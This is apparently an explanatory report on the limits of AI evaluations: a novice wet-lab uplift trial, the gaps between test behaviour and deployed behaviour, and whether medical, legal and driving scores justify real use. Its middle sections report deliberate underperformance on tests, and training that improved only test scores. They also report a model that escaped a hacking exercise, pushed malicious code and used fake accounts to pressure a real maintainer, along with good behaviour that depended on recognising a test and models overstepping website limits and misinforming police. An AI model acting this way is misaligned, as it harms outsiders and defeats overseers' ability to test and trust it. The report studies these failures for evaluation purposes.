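| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though cell culture came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. The researchers tested only for a benefit and did not correct for testing several tasks, so the cell culture result is suggestive rather than firm.

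Hong and colleagues also split the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them, all except the final step of molecular cloning. If the steps were independent coin tosses, the chance of leading at 21 or more would be about 1 in 180,000. But steps within a task are far from independent, because anyone who reached the last one had passed the earlier ones, and an early lead tends to persist.

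The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). Some benefit is therefore more likely than not, but the data are also compatible with a small reduction in the chance of success.

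Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks would predict that 1.2% of the internet group and 2.0% of the group with models would succeed at all three. Both predictions are much too low, because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. The predicted rate is also higher for the group with models, when in fact the internet group succeeded at all three more often.

### A doubling could have gone unnoticed

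Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. Only nine people across both groups did. One more success in the group with models would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall results as suggesting a positive trend.

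The models also dated from mid-2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Some participants barely consulted the models, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. However, people who used the models more were not detectably better at cell culture, so encouraging more use might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

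During the trial, participants who had the models became less convinced that the models helped, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

### Forecasters had expected more

The result is informative mainly because many people expected a different one. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

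The trial is much better evidence against these forecasts than about the ratio between the groups. If the true success rate with models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. At 16%, it would have been about 1 in 280. The trial couldn't distinguish a doubling of the success rate from no effect, but it could show that novices using these models in this laboratory rarely completed all three tasks within eight weeks.

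Forecasters changed their estimates fairly little after learning the result. Beforehand, their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the new median was 0.2%. A hypothetical repeat in which 25% of novices with models succeeded and only 5% without would have raised their median to 0.7%. A fivefold difference in the laboratory would thus have roughly doubled their estimate of the risk, which is reasonable if novices' laboratory skills are only one of several things that limit such outbreaks.

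### Alarm and reassurance

The novices with models made more progress on individual steps, but this produced no visible increase in completions, and 73 of the 77 did not complete the core tasks. An official who saw only the step results might be alarmed and expect many more of them to finish, because the group with models was ahead on almost every step and learned cell culture faster, and the computer study found a fourfold gain.

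The 5.2% and the 6.6% reflect only nine successes, and developers have since replaced the models tested. Another official who saw only those percentages would therefore have little basis for concluding that language models don't help novices in the laboratory, or even that they hinder them. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk.

Both mistakes come from using one measurement to draw conclusions about what the other measured. A fairer reading is that the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices somewhat, more clearly with cell culture than with molecular cloning, but not enough to make success at all three tasks common. Even this reading is only a starting point for a decision about a model released in late 2026.

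The reassuring conclusion often relies on novices' lack of tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on this barrier, because the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices managed cell culture with only the internet, though people often assume it requires hands-on teaching. But fewer than one in ten in either group succeeded at all three core tasks, so a lack of skill was still a considerable obstacle for most novices.

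### The threat the trial addresses

Luca Righetti, a METR researcher and one of the trial's senior authors, cautions in the METR post that the trial directly addresses only one threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. It doesn't test whether AI helps a team of experts design a new weapon, the capability that Anthropic found harder to rule out in 2026. Studies of experts would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Righetti still thinks the trial has some bearing on other threats, since benchmark scores in different domains often rise together.

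Even for novices, the trial does not closely match what a release decision must assess. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Most participants in the trial were still undergraduates, and only 22 of the 153 reported a bachelor's degree or higher. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology training may gain more from AI than complete novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, the trial would understate how much AI helps the people Anthropic's threshold describes.

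Another reason to expect an underestimate is that a trial like this measures the model and the user together. Righetti points out that many people are slow to learn to use AI well, and outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The computer study is consistent with this concern, since the models alone often did better than the people using them.

The trial could also overstate what a novice could do in the real world. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, particularly molecular cloning. Participants never had to join the tasks into one workflow. Success at all three core tasks is therefore closer to the end-to-end task than a benchmark score is, but it still only demonstrates component skills. Righetti doesn't claim to know whether the errors in the two directions cancel, and would like future studies to find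 out.

Another limit is that trials are slow. The whole project took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes running trials regularly to check the benchmarks, which evaluators can run on every new model.

### What newer models might change

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why the models had not helped more. They are part of a joint team from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The team started with molecular cloning, the only task at which the group with models had done worse.

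The original data suggested that hands-on skill was the obstacle for novices with models. The models seemed to have solved the first step, choosing the right materials, which requires only a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to complete the task.

But many of the 56 had asked for several options, and the correct ones were only some of those they were given. The notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 others, who could have succeeded, 12 did. That is a 41% success rate in the hands-on part, compared with 21% on the original count. The transcripts also show that the models often gave incorrect advice.

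This changes the explanation of the result more than the result itself. At least part of what looked like a lack of practical skill was the models failing at a step they could in principle have done well. If all 60 people had made the right choices and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans similarly caution that some of those who chose wrongly might have failed anyway.

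The SecureBio and RAND team found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. The team concludes that future trials could find more uplift. This is plausible, but the reanalysis involved no new laboratory work, and better answers to old questions don't show how many novices would finish the workflow.

Newer models still seem to struggle to put the steps together. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tests whether models can plan a complete molecular cloning experiment. Frontier models could simulate many of the individual operations but did not reliably combine them into a plan that would work. Faulty plans typically looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required could see the mistake, so a novice would probably follow a plan that an expert could correct.

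Computer tests can also understate a model's ability. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, and all three physical runs succeeded, a better record than the model had in simulation. The researchers attribute this tentatively to showing the model each error message until its instructions ran, whereas in simulation it did not always check its own work. Three successes are too few to establish a rate, since a model with a 37% success rate would have a 5% chance of succeeding three times out of three. But a robot also does some of the manual work, so the poor results of novices working by hand are weak evidence of what people with such equipment could do.

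*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory evaluation in which OpenAI has begun testing how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. Because the laboratory is simulated, even a high score would not establish how well the model would perform with real equipment.

Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters to predict the result of a 2026 repeat of the Active Site trial with newer models. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected only 7% of novices with models to complete the core sequence, rising to 11% by 2030. They forecast this before the reanalysis showed how often wrong advice had held people back, so they may have blamed too much of the failure on a lack of practical skill. A repeat could test this by adding a third group that receives the correct answer to the computer step of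 molecular cloning. If that group did no better than the others, the hands-on work would be the main obstacle.

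## Why might a model do after release what it did not do in testing?

Evaluators can fail to get the most out of a model, as novices in the biology trials often did. A test score depends on both the model and the set-up around it, including the instructions, the tools and the time allowed. After release, many people will try other set-ups, and some will get more out of the model than the evaluators did. A model can also behave worse after release without being any more capable, because it meets different situations or because it behaved well only in situations that seemed to be tests.

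### Set-ups the testers didn't try

Suppose one in a hundred reasonable set-ups would let a model complete a dangerous task. Evaluators who try 20 of them have an 18% chance of finding one that works. A thousand users who each try a different one are almost certain to find one, even if they are no more skilled than the evaluators. Only one of them has to publish it for others to use it.

Even a change of instructions can have a large and unpredictable effect on what a model does. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone for its owner. From real use of more than 130 apps, they collected 700 moments when the agent's next action could do harm. In one, the user has asked for a song and the app shows a page selling a subscription. The agent can act safely by asking the user before paying, act unsafely by subscribing, or do nothing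 useful, such as by tapping somewhere irrelevant.

The standard instructions told agents to check with the user whenever they might need further permission. The researchers also tried minimal instructions, which let an agent go ahead if the user's request already gave enough permission. With the minimal instructions, the share of cases in which the agent did nothing useful rose from 30.0% to 46.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 38.0% to 51.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but fell slightly for GPT-5.5, from 37.7% to 34.5%. An evaluator who had tried only one set of instructions could not have known which models would be useful more often with the other.

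Tools can matter more than wording. Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots from 200 of the cases, so the models couldn't see the screen. On average, the models then took a relevant action, safe or unsafe, in only 23% of cases, compared with about 65% when they had screenshots. The rate of unsafe actions was 4.1% without screenshots and 13.0% with them. These differences give an estimate of what happens when somebody gives a model a tool that it lacked in testing.

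Tests with small computing budgets also miss some of what a model can do. With ten times as much computation, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 60% more steps of The Last Ones but still never finished the attack, so the gain shows up only if the evaluator counts steps rather than finished attacks. Time limits can have a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks on another simulated network took a median of 42.6 hours, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 40 hours would have missed at least half of them.

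Developers and users also keep improving models after the first round of tests. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it compute for longer before it answers. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can repeat the tests after each such change. If a company publishes the weights, other people will make the changes, and nobody has to repeat the tests.

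There is no standard correction for these effects. The measured ones range from slightly negative to a near tripling, depending on the model and the task. Evaluators can put more effort into elicitation and leave a margin, but the size of that margin depends on their judgment of what other people will find.

### Underperforming on purpose

A model may also score low because it or its developer has a reason to avoid a high score. If a high score on a hacking test triggers restrictions, a developer could train the model to fail that test. A model could also fail deliberately without such training if it infers that a high score will have consequences that conflict with its aims.

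*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a December 2024 paper by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, used multiplication problems to test whether models would deliberately underperform. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of them right when it had a reason to do well, but only 34% when it had read a document implying that its developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored too high. The researchers had made the incentive obvious, so the result shows that a model can deliberately underperform, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests. The model is also long out of date.

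Even a small chance that a model deliberately underperformed in testing can change a release decision. In the earlier example of the 100 laboratory protocols, the developer released the model assuming that only 5% of capable models would score as low as it did. If one capable model in 30 deliberately underperformed, that figure would rise to about 8.2%. Given the costs in that example, withholding the model would then cost less than releasing it.

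Clymer and colleagues' inability argument requires training the model further on the test tasks. This should expose a model that is holding back, but only if the model can't resist the training. Such training is also harder for tasks where nobody has a correct answer to train on or a reliable way to check the model's answer.

### Training that improves the test score alone

A test of how a model tends to behave can mislead even if the evaluators elicited everything the model can do. Developers train models to behave well and then test whether they do, but the training may improve behaviour only in situations like those in the test.

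*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) compared several ways of training older Claude models. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved the model's score on that test, but not its results on separate audits of its behaviour. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was getting better.

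Broader training carried over further. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the fictional test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

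The same improvement in a score can be stronger or weaker evidence about how a model will behave in new situations, depending on how the developer achieved it. A good result on situations unlike anything in the training is better evidence than a good result on familiar ones. An outsider usually can't tell which kind of result a published score reflects, because developers seldom disclose their training data in enough detail.

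### Saying one thing and doing another

Many propensity tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers do not reliably predict how the same model will behave as an agent, when software feeds it information and carries out its commands.

In an example from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, an evaluator uses a questionnaire to tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and to ask whether it will. A real agent in that position would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade, and would have to work out that the upgrade meant its own replacement. It could also do many things besides answer yes or no. To predict the agent's behaviour from the questionnaire, an evaluator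 has to assume that the model's answers match its behaviour once it has tools, and that its behaviour in one situation matches its behaviour in others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case against the first assumption preliminary and consider this an open empirical question.

An incident in July 2026 led to some unusually direct evidence on this question. UK AISI was testing how well several models could hack, using a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deployed in June, went outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real software project that had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code.

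The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs by several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

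During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at UK AISI by replaying the incident in a simulated environment with no internet access. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real and uninvolved person. They let the model continue the task in some replays, and stopped to ask it about the maintainer in others.

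With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. When it carried on with the task, it kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. A questionnaire would have recorded the model's correct answer without revealing that it was about to attack.

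Most of the other models tested also showed such a gap, but its size depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. They also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. These choices affect the comparison between models more than the finding about Mythos 5, which had the most extreme result on nearly every measure.

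Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file in the project that developers commonly keep for an AI coding assistant. In 12%, it cited the 2026 date, which was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have rewarded whatever conclusions let the model finish its task. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because they had no detailed information about the training.

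### Good behaviour in a recognised test

The institute also built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack somebody outside the exercise. Eight models went through them, with these results:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
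| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable version, or the same model in an easier environment, might well go further. Opus 4.8's 8% could also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the exercise was unfinished when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process.

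Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for stopping, but it may have recognised that it was in a test. In the hacking exercises, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is weak evidence of what it will do in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say with confidence that the newer models were better aligned. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

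Some simple algebra shows how much could depend on the answer. Let *q* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. Let *a* be its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *b* its rate in the others. The rate that evaluators observe is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and testers observe misbehavior in 0.3% of all runs. If the model suspects a test in 90% of runs, it misbehaves in 3% of the rest. If it suspects one in 99% of runs, it misbehaves in 30% of the rest. The 90% and 99% are invented, but the rate when the model doesn't suspect a test is the better guide to real use, where it presumably has less reason to suspect one. The same problem affects a clean record. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, but if it suspected a test in 270 of them, only the other 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't.

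Evaluators can read the model's written reasoning and look separately at the runs where that reasoning never mentions a test. This helps, but a model might suspect a test without writing it down.

A model may also behave worse in a test than it would after release because it believes its surroundings are simulated. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was true. It might have been more careful with a real project, in which case 32% is an overestimate. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while writing that the person was simulated, so models can hold this belief in real settings too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that such beliefs appear in 0.76% of the company's real internal traffic. They recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says that nothing is real.

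### Behaviour that appears only in use

Some behaviour takes longer to appear than a test lasts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before letting Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, work more widely as an agent inside the company. Anthropic later acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours emerged only in the monitored internal use that followed. The company had already been worried about long runs on connected systems, but these were hard to test properly in a short time.

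Other behaviour is so odd that nobody would think to test for it. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that Claude models had taken on real websites: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that should have required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in their own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

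Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less serious than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. That seems right about the harm, but for predicting behaviour the cases are in one way more worrying than a hacking exercise, where the model has been told to attack something. Nobody had asked for anything harmful in these cases, so a benchmark of harmful requests would not have revealed that a model might give false information to the police.

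Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders and was probably necessary, but it makes the tests less like real use, because many customers will give the model a live connection.

Misbehaviour can also go unnoticed in test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in July the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained access to real outside systems, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Until August, even an honest account of Claude's behaviour in testing would have omitted one of its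 worst actions.

### Harmless, or just incapable

A low rate of harm is reassuring if the model chose not to do harm. If it merely failed to do anything, the rate may rise as soon as someone improves the model or gives it better tools. Many safety scores combine the two. Here are four of the eight phone agents that Tang and colleagues tested, on the 684 cases that the researchers could score automatically:

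| Agent | Score on ordinary phone tasks | Did no harm | Took the safe action | Took the unsafe action | Did nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 89.6% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 92.1% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 65.2% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 90.5% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |

AutoGLM took unsafe actions slightly less often than Gemini, mostly because it tapped in the wrong place. It also took the safe action less than a third as often. When it did act, it chose the unsafe action a third of the time. If an upgrade let it act as often as Gemini does, and its propensity to choose the unsafe action stayed the same, its rate of unsafe actions would rise from 9.5% to about 24%.

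The screenshot experiment supports this reading. Removing the screenshots cut unsafe actions by two thirds, but the share of relevant actions that were unsafe barely fell, from roughly 20% to 18%.

Tang and colleagues also found that the agents' scores on ordinary phone tasks had a correlation of 0.91 with how often they took any relevant action, but only 0.24 with how often they chose safely when they did act. They conclude that general ability does not reliably predict safe choices.

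That contrast is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on AutoGLM, which has by far the lowest general score. Among the other seven agents, the correlations are 0.79 and 0.71, so the more capable agents did tend to choose more safely. Comparing two agents gives better evidence for the conclusion. Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 have almost the same general score (though Opus was marked under a more lenient rule), so an official who knew only those scores could not have predicted that Opus would choose safely in 88% of the cases where it acted and MobileAgent in 31%.

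The same confusion affects benchmarks that developers use to compare models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for agents by running them on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks and measures how much of each task it completes. The audit's safety score is one minus that share, so a model gets the same credit for failing as for refusing. Among the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest, scored best. It may have refused often, but the score alone can't distinguish refusal from failure.

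Another of the benchmarks, R-Judge, has a different weakness. It asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and its headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a proportion *π* of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

F1 = 2*π* / (1 + *π*)

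On R-Judge, *π* is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Llama-3.1-8B behaved almost like the program, labelling only 4% of the safe records as safe.

The three main benchmarks measure different behaviour and ranked the same models quite differently, so a developer can't use one agent-safety score in place of another. The audit also shows that small samples can mislead, a caution that applies to the phone study. With seven models, recognising harmless records on R-Judge appeared to trade off against doing well on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

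### What propensity tests are still good for

Testing propensity is still useful, because bad results are harder to explain away than good ones. A model that behaves well may have recognised the test, learned its contents or failed to act, but these possibilities don't explain bad behaviour nearly as well. That is why OpenAI could reasonably use bad results when it decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra.

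Good results can be informative too if the tests are varied enough. In the study by Kutasov and colleagues, the separate audits that exposed the limits of the narrow training were also tests of behaviour. UK AISI has tested models in 297 scenarios where they act as research agents inside AI companies, varying the purpose of the research, the method and whether the work threatened the model's own continued operation. A model that behaves well in all of these is less likely to have learned one narrow lesson, and if it misbehaves, evaluators can see which changes affect its behaviour. UK AISI urges caution, partly because the scenarios cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

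Making tests more realistic makes it harder for models to recognize that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., April 2026) reports that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish simulated runs from real deployment data. The hacking exercises suggest that newer models may be better at recognizing tests, so evaluators would need to repeat the check for each model.

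Evaluators can also compare test results with behaviour in use, as OpenAI does when it replays old conversations and then checks its forecasts against real traffic. The July incident allows a similar, rough comparison. In UK AISI's original runs, Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in about one run in five and took nearly all the unsanctioned actions. It was also the worst of the eight models in the simulated exercises, but at a rate of 60%. The two rates count different things, and the simulated runs began after a series of failed attempts, which may have made a desperate approach more likely. The researchers had also modelled the exercises on the incident, so the agreement is not a successful prediction. A fairer test would rank the next few models in the exercises before anyone uses them, then check whether monitoring of their real work puts them in the same order.

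## Do good test scores justify high-stakes use?

A low score is reassuring when a test measures a dangerous capability, but a hospital, law firm or transport regulator deciding whether to rely on an AI system looks for a high one. A model that fails a medical exam probably can't give good medical advice, which is a good reason not to use it, but a pass shows only that the model has one of the things it needs to give good advice.

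### Medical advice for the public

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and their supporters have proposed chatbots as a "new front door" to healthcare. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested that idea on 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

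The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

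People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The models' knowledge was lost at two points in the conversations. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, well below their rate when given the full scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and 16 of them began with only part of the necessary information. Second, in roughly half of the conversations where the model did mention a relevant condition, the participant's final answer included no relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 possible conditions on average, only about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at identifying the correct ones.

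The models made errors too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to the same model in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues selected 236 exam-style questions about the same conditions and found that the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, were not much better predictors. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results on that task were unrelated to real people's. A conversation with a simulated patient is much more like real use than an exam is, but the simulation left out the variety in how people describe their symptoms and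 react to advice.

The trial also differs from real use. Participants were reading about an illness rather than suffering from one, and a person with a real headache might describe it better and take the answer more seriously. The models date from 2024, and later ones may ask better questions. The low figures are therefore weak evidence about how a patient would do with a model released in late 2026, but much better evidence that a developer can't use an exam to establish how patients would do.

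### A tool for clinicians

Other medical uses have gone well. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its clinicians AI Consult, which uses an OpenAI model to check their notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compares clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

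This arrangement avoids much of what went wrong in the Oxford trial. A trained clinician has already questioned the patient and written down what matters, and can judge whether a warning makes sense. Penda had to work to get clinicians to use the tool, so another clinic that only installed it might see a smaller benefit.

OpenAI took part in the study and has an interest in a good result. Fewer errors in the records don't guarantee healthier patients, and the study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards. Still, Penda can use this evidence to decide whether to use the tool in its own clinics. A hospital that wanted the tool for intensive care would have to show that the benefit carries over to that setting, or run its own study.

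### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools made a bolder claim on less evidence. Reynolds recounts that they advertised their products as free of hallucinations because the tools use retrieval, which means they search a database of real legal documents and base their answers on what they find. A preregistered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues (2025) then found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

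Retrieval addresses one cause of false answers, since a model working from memory may invent a case. But the search can return the wrong case, or one that a later court has overruled, and the model can misstate a case that it retrieved correctly. A real citation may also fail to support the sentence it is attached to, which Magesh and colleagues also counted as a hallucination. The vendors had good reason to expect fewer invented cases, but they took this to mean that the answers would be reliable.

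At a rate of 17%, a lawyer who asked ten independent questions would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucination. That calculation assumes the benchmark rate applies to the lawyer's own questions. But Magesh and colleagues included some deliberately difficult questions, such as ones with a false premise, and lawyers may ask easier ones. The vendors have also had time to improve their products. The 17% rate refutes the claim that the tools never hallucinate, but a law firm shouldn't take it as the error rate for its own work. The firm can measure that rate on its own files instead of inferring it from the benchmark.

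### How far a car would have to drive

Developers of driverless cars can collect direct evidence of safety by driving the cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles they would need. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

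The distance depends heavily on how common the failure is:

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed to show a rate no higher | Miles needed to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column assumes that the cars really are 20% better than people, and that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The middle column is a minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

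Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, at least where deaths are concerned. Developers would also need other methods, such as simulation, and some uncertainty would remain when the public started riding.

### What 271 million miles cover

The driverless taxi company Waymo has now driven about that far. It reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had in the same cities, roughly 183 instead of about 1,024. They also had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, about three instead of 58.

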